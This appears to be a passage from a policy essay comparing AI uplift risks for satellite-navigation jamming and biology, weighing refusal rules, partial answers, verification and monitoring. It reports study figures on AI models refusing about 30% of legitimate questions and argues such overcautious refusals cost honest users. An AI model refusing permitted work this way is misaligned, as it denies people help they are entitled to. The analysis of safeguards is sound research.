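Now suppose that one successful navigation attack in 10,000 causes an accident that costs $1 billion. The 30 extra successes then cause 0.003 extra accidents a year on average, which adds another $3 million and doubles the expected annual loss. An estimate that averages a few hundred ordinary jamming cases would miss that half of the loss, because an accident this rare would probably never appear in the incident record.

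The navigation figure is small only by comparison. When many people are attempting attacks, a model that improves their odds by just three percentage points still adds thirty incidents a year in which crews have to work without satellite guidance.

The formula also assumes a fixed number of attempts, but an assistant may change that number. If its answers made jamming look easy and 50 more people tried it, they would add 31.5 successes at the new rate, slightly more than the 30 added by the higher success rate. When most attempts already succeed, persuading more people to try does more harm than teaching them. In biology, almost every attempt fails, so teaching does more harm than persuading, and developers have more reason to worry about assistants improving attackers' skills.

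Righetti's published model has the same basic form, with more factors. Righetti estimates that without AI coaching, the chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker or very small group is 0.15% a year, close to the 0.1% implied by the invented biology example. With AI coaching, Righetti's estimate rises to 1%, while the example's rises to only 0.3%. Righetti also expects a much larger loss per epidemic, about 2.5 million deaths, and estimates 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion. This is fifty times the figure in the table.

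Righetti's estimate assumes AI systems that could enable another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and could also help attackers produce workable plans. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no gain close to that size, though newer models may do better. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed Righetti's model were somewhat less pessimistic, and their typical estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. Both estimates are very uncertain, and Righetti's own range for the chance of an epidemic with AI coaching runs from 0.15% to 13% a year.

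A trillion-dollar loss makes almost any probability look important, and the probabilities here are hard to measure. A trial would need nearly 80,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.01% to 0.03%. Researchers therefore have to estimate such probabilities from easier tasks, expert opinion and past attacks, all of which can mislead. Even so, the biology figure would have to be more than 300 times too high before navigation, accidents included, mattered more, so the comparison does not require much precision.

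### Where the contrast weakens

An airliner crash is as irreversible as an epidemic for the people on board and their families, but it does not cause further crashes. For navigation to match biology in the example, one successful attack in 15 would have to end in a billion-dollar accident, and the rate in recorded interference is far lower. This justifies less caution than in biology, but accidents should still count when deciding what an assistant should explain.

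Interference can also coincide with other failures, which the British estimate excludes by assumption. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an accident when the backups work and a one in 100 chance when they don't, and that the backups are out of action 1% of the time. That 1% then contributes about as much risk as the other 99%, so backups are a good reason to worry less about navigation only as long as someone maintains them. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK government tells operators of essential services to consider how their plans would work if several emergencies happened at once.

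Focusing on the largest catastrophes may also leave no one responsible for other serious harms. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, Zvi (2026) calls it odd that Anthropic leaves hacking out of its core threats. He understands the argument that hacking is not catastrophic enough by itself, but thinks a developer has to deal with it in practice. The same applies to attacks on navigation, where the likely harms are moderate and frequent.

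In biology, experts disagree about the main barrier. If tacit knowledge stops nearly all novices, a chatbot's explanations add little. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute that it does, partly by pointing to a Norwegian extremist who managed complex chemistry for a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can acquire difficult practical skills in chemistry, but not necessarily in virology. In a small laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024, all eight participants did surprisingly well, including those without AI. However, the tasks were basic, and novices did worse in the much larger trial that followed. The barrier is probably real but lower than many biologists once assumed.

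Some dangerous biological information is also public. The mouse virus paper has been in print for 25 years, and Righetti notes that many detailed laboratory instructions are openly available, though some are incomplete or scattered across different papers. The reasoning differs because a small uplift from combining public information can do far more harm in biology. A developer can therefore consistently accept "it's already public" as a reason to answer a question about jamming but not one about a pathogen.

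Strict caution carries its own risk in biology, because epidemics also arise naturally. Lewis and colleagues describe the dispute over experiments that made bird flu more contagious. Publishing the results might have helped an attacker, but withholding them would have made it harder to watch for the same changes in wild strains. The UK government puts the chance of a pandemic at between 5% and 25% over five years. Righetti's estimate for a lone attacker without AI coaching is about 0.75% over the same period, and it reaches the bottom of the government's range only with AI coaching. If filters slow down work on vaccines and surveillance, people can die as a result, and in a pandemic the deaths could number in the millions.

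## When an assistant should refuse

An assistant's refusal threshold is the point at which it should stop answering, or answer only in part. AI developers have written detailed thresholds for biology and hacking, but for attacks on transport they rely mostly on general bans on causing harm. Those bans don't specify how an assistant should respond to a question that a pilot, a student and an attacker might all ask in the same words.

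### What the current rules cover

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* comes closest to naming attacks on transport and navigation systems. Users may not "facilitate the destruction or disruption of critical infrastructure", and the examples include transportation systems. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), the list in April 2026 had air traffic control systems instead, so the newer wording more clearly includes ships and railways. ConductAtlas says the current policy took effect on 12 November 2026.

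Anthropic's ban applies to what people do with its models, so a user can still ask why airliners lose track of their position, since the question doesn't disrupt anything. Anthropic also permits security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test, but that exemption appears in its rules on computer systems. An engineer testing a receiver's resistance to false radio signals can't be sure that the exemption also applies to the rule on infrastructure.

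The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version has no separate rule on transport or navigation, but two general rules apply. First, models must not give "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property. If information has both harmful and legitimate uses, models should offer neutral facts and leave out step-by-step instructions, calculations and strategic insights that could increase the risk. Second, models must refuse to help anyone who reveals an illicit purpose, even with information they would give to somebody else. Neither users nor the companies that build products on OpenAI's models can switch these rules off.

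A separate document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), governs which safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It keeps nuclear and radiological threats on a list for further research. To be tracked, a capability must meet five criteria, and jamming and spoofing seem to fail at least one of them:

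| OpenAI's criterion | Jamming and spoofing |
|---|---|
| Plausible: AI could lead to severe harm | Doubtful, because of the definition of severe harm |
| Measurable | Probably, though nobody appears to have published a trial |
| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Very unlikely from one attacker |
| Net new: impossible with the tools of 2021 | No for jamming, perhaps for spoofing by novices |
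| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes, since the effects are immediate |

Severity is the criterion that most clearly excludes navigation from the framework. By the estimate described earlier, even a week without satellite navigation would cost Britain only £7.6 billion, and no individual could cause such an outage. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many lesser harms, so the Model Spec can still cover a subject that the framework leaves out.

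Some attacks on aircraft could fall under OpenAI's cybersecurity category. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced the first model to reach the company's highest cybersecurity level. With the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This might matter for aircraft systems that outsiders can reach over a network. OpenAI's categories may also change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its safety framework.

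Governments have focused on much the same dangers. In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU code lists four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 had similar categories, plus one for AI research.

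California's law sets its threshold for harm at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident, which is much lower than OpenAI's threshold. An airliner crash could easily exceed that, but the law counts only certain causes, such as a cyberattack that an AI system carries out without meaningful human oversight, or expert help with a biological weapon. A chatbot's advice on jamming would not normally qualify. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the term "systemic" risk for the dangers in both the Californian and the European law, so it has the same focus.

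### The law on jamming and the law on explaining it

American law forbids the use, sale and import of jammers, with narrow exceptions mainly for the federal government. Drivers who want privacy are not exempt, so the man at Newark faced a penalty. Damaging or disabling an airliner is a separate federal crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Alani, the mechanic in Miami, pleaded guilty to attempting this crime.

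Asking how a jammer works is legal, and explaining it is legal in most circumstances. The 1999 law against teaching people to make weapons covers explosives and weapons of mass destruction, not jammers. Someone who knowingly helps a particular person commit a crime can be guilty of aiding it, but giving a stranger a general explanation is very different. Courts have not settled how these principles apply to a company whose chatbot gave the explanation. The lawsuit over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge raises a similar question.

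For most questions, developers therefore have to decide for themselves whether an assistant should answer. Constitutional protection of speech limits what the government can ban, but it does not require a company to answer anyone.

Because hardly anyone may lawfully operate a jammer, a developer can infer that hardly any of its users have a lawful use for operating instructions. By contrast, many scientists may lawfully grow viruses, and many security specialists may lawfully break into a client's network. Far more people need to know what jamming does to a receiver than how to operate a jammer, and learning this is legal.

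### Four possible rules

The simplest rule is to refuse everything about jamming, spoofing and avionics security. Users can predict it, attackers cannot talk the assistant into giving them one detail at a time, and the assistant does not have to estimate uplift during a conversation. Anthropic's biology filters work somewhat like this in a narrow area, with exemptions for vetted scientists. In navigation, the rule would deny pilots explanations that aviation authorities want them to have. It would also miss attackers who asked about ordinary electronics without mentioning satellites. OpenAI rejects refusals based on a word alone, and says a model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for a user who shows no wish to build one.

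At the other extreme, an assistant could provide any information that is public. OpenAI once came close to this policy, even for weapons of mass destruction. *Openai model spec behavior rules guidelines artificial intelligence*, an article on the first Model Spec of May 2024, reproduces an instruction to provide information by default if it was "generally easy to find online". This policy holds an assistant to the same standard as a library, and saves honest users from having to look up the same information with a search engine.

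OpenAI's October 2025 rule on hazardous information no longer includes that default. On privacy, the company takes the opposite position and tells its models to withhold private details about people even if they are available somewhere online. The same objection applies to attack planning, because each fact may be available separately even if the full plan is not. An assistant could follow the rule and still assemble the kind of plan GAO's investigators obtained. It is also unclear whether a diagnosis of one person's technical problem counts as public when only its underlying principles are published.

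Judging a request by how much the answer would add to what an attacker can already do deals with both problems. Pilots would get their explanations because those add almost nothing. OpenAI applies this idea to whole models. It requires strong biological safeguards when a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Fixing the year prevents the baseline from rising each time a competitor releases a more helpful model.

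In a single conversation, though, an assistant cannot measure how much its answer adds. It has no control group and does not know what the user has already read, tried or bought. Researchers needed eight weeks and 153 people to get one imprecise estimate for laboratory work. Applying the rule literally would also be absurd, because the assistant would help a specialist attacker, who gains little from an answer, and refuse a first-year student, who gains a lot.

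Developers can avoid that result by judging every answer against the same imaginary user, who has equipment and opportunity and lacks only knowledge. The assistant then has to judge features of the answer, such as whether it supplies working detail, corrects a fault or fits a method to a target. These features only roughly indicate uplift, but the assistant can observe them.

The remaining rule is to judge by signs of intent. It lets an assistant refuse to give harmless information, such as the campus map in CCDH's test, to someone who has announced a harmful plan. OpenAI calls giving that information in such cases "an implicit endorsement" of the plan.

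A rule based on intent mostly catches people who are careless or want to be stopped, because other attackers can keep quiet about their intent or lie. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use", or what other safeguards exist. Prakash and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with questions about tracking devices.

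A user's stated intent is better evidence for refusing than for answering. Few people other than novelists and jokers falsely say they want to bring down an aircraft, but anyone can claim to be a pilot. If that claim were enough to get an answer, attackers would soon learn to make it. OpenAI makes no exception for a good cause in its rule on hazardous information, and it forbids its models to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

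### The rules applied to six kinds of question

The four rules give different answers less often than one might expect. The table covers cases where the user has expressed no intent to cause harm beyond what the question implies.

| Kind of question | Refuse the topic | Answer what is public | Judge by what the answer adds | Judge by intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How interference affects a flight | Refuse | Answer | Answer | Answer |
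| What a crew should do | Refuse | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| How investigators attributed a past incident | Refuse | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| How to protect a receiver | Refuse | Answer | Mostly answer | Answer |
| How to make an interfering device work | Refuse | Answer if published | Refuse | Often answer |
| How to match a method to a named place and time | Refuse | Answer if the parts are published | Refuse | Usually refuse |

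Official bulletins and newspapers already cover the first three kinds, so only a ban on the whole topic would exclude them. A wrong answer endangers a crew more than a forbidden one does, so an assistant should refer pilots to their airline's procedures and the current official bulletin. OpenAI promises ChatGPT users "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information", which should include answering a pilot's question about false terrain warnings.

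Explaining why investigators suspected a ship helps readers judge the accusation. A user may then ask how to avoid such suspicion, and that advice would help only a suspect. Both answers may draw on the same facts, so the assistant has to consider what the user wants to do with them.

Questions about protecting a receiver are the hardest to classify, because describing a defence reveals something about the weakness it covers. Most of this advice is still worth giving, since buyers need to know which features to ask for and network engineers need to know what their clocks will do when the signal disappears. A working demonstration of an unrepaired flaw is different, even if an engineer asks for it. It belongs in the information-sharing cell of Swire's table, and a public chatbot cannot tell whether the user is one of the few people who should have it.

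The rules differ most on requests for help making an interfering device work. Under the availability rule, an assistant would repeat anything already published. If it relied on intent, it would help a hobbyist who sounds merely curious. If it judged by what its answer adds, it would refuse, especially when the user describes a fault and asks for a remedy, because troubleshooting comes closest to replacing tacit knowledge. Refusing would not have stopped the drivers and thieves in the incident record, but it does very little harm, since so few people may lawfully use the answer. It probably prevents more attacks in spoofing, where skill has mattered more.

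An assistant should refuse most firmly when asked to match an attack method to a named place and time, because it would be combining the information and tailoring it to the target, leaving the user only to carry out the attack. Organisations that plan official exercises can rely on their own specialists and permits. A place and a date are not suspicious by themselves, however. For example, an assistant should answer a dispatcher who asks whether interference is likely near Helsinki tomorrow.

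### Answering in part

An assistant can answer part of a request and refuse the rest. It can explain what spoofing is, why it worries airlines and what the law says about it, but decline to explain how to carry it out.

OpenAI introduced a training method for such answers, called safe completion, with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier training had mainly taught models to decide whether to fulfil or refuse a request. Under safe completion, OpenAI instead scores the model's answer. It penalises answers that break the safety rules and gives safe answers higher scores the more helpful they are. The model can therefore score well on an ambiguous question without correctly guessing the user's motives.

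The method depends on someone recognising which part of an answer is dangerous. When a user asks for the steps to build a bomb, OpenAI's Model Spec recommends declining but offering to discuss general engineering steps from harmless fields such as robotics. That would satisfy many curious users, but it could be the wrong reply to someone who already has the other parts and is stuck on a general engineering problem.

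OpenAI lets its models translate, summarise or paraphrase restricted material that a user has pasted in, because the user already has it and the added risk is minimal. The models may not fill in missing parts or correct harmful instructions. This reasoning is sound for translation, which many other tools can do. It is weaker for a paraphrase that makes a specialist's paper clear to a beginner, who may have the paper without understanding it. For a technical paper on spoofing, a summary of the findings is unlikely to help an attacker much, but a thorough explanation of the method might.

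### Verified access and monitoring

Some professionals need more than a partial answer. Anthropic lets users apply for adjusted safeguards through a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, but its policy lists no equivalent for aviation or satellite navigation. A specialist in aircraft software might qualify for the cyber program, but an engineer who works on radio receivers doesn't fit either program very well.

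Credentials would be relatively easy to check in aviation, because regulators license pilots and controllers and approve manufacturers and repair companies. But most licensed people do not need attack methods, and some people who do, such as university researchers and makers of receivers for ships or mobile networks, have no aviation licence. A verification programme would have to check the project as well as the person, including who owns the equipment and who has authorised the test.

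Checking a credential also doesn't reveal a user's intent. Alani would have passed any check of his employment, and another insider might want a chatbot's help with a system outside his own speciality. A company should therefore still set limits for verified users and keep enough records to investigate if something goes wrong.

An assistant usually applies all four rules to one question at a time, a weakness that monitoring the whole conversation addresses. A user may ask first how interference affects aircraft, then about equipment, and finally about a place and a date. Each question may look like natural curiosity, but together they amount to a plan. An assistant that considers the whole conversation can answer the early questions without treating them as suspect and refuse the later ones.

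Companies also monitor use outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists monitoring and answer-blocking safeguards among the company's protections. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. That total covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many users were interested in infrastructure.

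Monitoring is expensive and reduces users' privacy. Constantin reports a computing overhead of about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring. A pilot describing an incident at work, or a journalist discussing a confidential source, may be reluctant to use an assistant if somebody might review the conversation. Anthropic tells users that a blocked answer "does not by itself indicate a violation", which offers some reassurance to people whose work involves asking about alarming subjects.

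### What it costs to refuse

When information is already public, an assistant's answer is less useful to an attacker, and a refusal also does less harm to everyone else. A pilot whose question is refused, for example, can usually read the official bulletin instead. For simple questions, an answer gives an attacker little help and a refusal does little harm. Both effects grow for harder questions. When an assistant refuses those, an engineer loses an explanation that would have saved days of work, a student may give up on the subject, and a journalist may repeat a mistaken claim about who jammed an airport.

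A determined attacker, however, will probably keep trying after a refusal, as GAO's investigators did, while a student with a passing interest has much less reason to persist. A weak safeguard may therefore deter mainly honest users.

No published study seems to measure how often assistants refuse legitimate questions about navigation, but results from biology suggest that some models could refuse many of them. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested four models on a set of legitimate biology questions. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none.

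A model that refuses nothing will never refuse a legitimate question, so Mahato also compared legitimate questions with closely matched ones that a model should refuse. In one set of 104 pairs, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 92 of the questions it should have refused (88.5%) and 31 of the legitimate ones (29.8%). The difference, 58.7 percentage points, measures its selectivity. An older Gemini model had a selectivity of zero in a similar test, meaning it refused both kinds of question at the same rate.

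The errors were concentrated near the boundary. In another part of the study, Opus 4.5 refused none of the ordinary biology tasks in the final test, but it refused 21 of 47 harmless questions on sensitive topics. A pilot's question about spoofing is much more like the second group. The comparison is limited because no independent experts had confirmed the labels in the set of 104 pairs, and developers have put far more effort into biology filters than into anything on navigation.

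Adding another filter does not repair these errors. Let *P* be 1 if the model itself refuses a question and 0 if it doesn't, and let *D* be the same for a filter that a second company adds afterwards. The user gets an unrestricted answer only if both are 0:

final restriction = *P* + (1 − *P*) × *D*

An airline that builds a training assistant on a general model can add a filter to restrict more questions, but the filter cannot remove the restrictions the model already applies. In Mahato's 104 pairs of questions, adding one filter restricted 11 more legitimate questions and no more illegitimate ones.

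Some of the experimental filters also reacted more to an answer's form than to its content. When Mahato removed the part of one filter that detected numbered steps, 37.3% of the filter's decisions changed. Commercial filters may be much better, but this mistake would be especially unfortunate in aviation, where emergency procedures are often written as numbered steps.

Partial answers are also hard to check. Mahato edited answers to add or remove information and asked automatic graders which change had been made. Graders that scored several qualities at once were right in only 36% to 59% of cases, far below the 90% the study required. They did better when they scored one quality at a time and chose from a few ordered levels. A developer that trains a model to leave out dangerous details therefore cannot assume that an automatic grader will detect whether the model has left them out.

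A rough calculation shows how much these mistakes matter in each field. Suppose that one person in 10,000 who asks about a sensitive topic is an attacker, and that an assistant refuses 88.5% of attackers and 29.8% of everyone else. It then turns away nearly 3,400 legitimate users for every attacker. With the invented figures for attempts and losses in the previous section, including the rare accidents in navigation, the break-even points are:

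| | Navigation | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided per refused attacker | $6,000 | $200 million |
| Wrong refusals per refused attacker | 3,400 | 3,400 |
| Cost per wrong refusal at which refusing stops being worthwhile | about $1.80 | about $59,000 |

In navigation, refusals would do more harm than good if legitimate users lost an average of a few minutes' work each, though the same error rate could be worth accepting in biology. The calculation overstates the benefit of refusing, because it assumes that a refused attacker can't get help by trying again or by using another chatbot.

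The result depends heavily on what share of the people asking are attackers. If one in ten people who want to match a method to a named place and time is an attacker, refusing them all means only nine wrong refusals for each attacker. The break-even cost rises to about $670 per person, and few people with an innocent reason to ask would lose that much. A developer can therefore refuse these requests firmly and still answer nearly everything that pilots and controllers ask.
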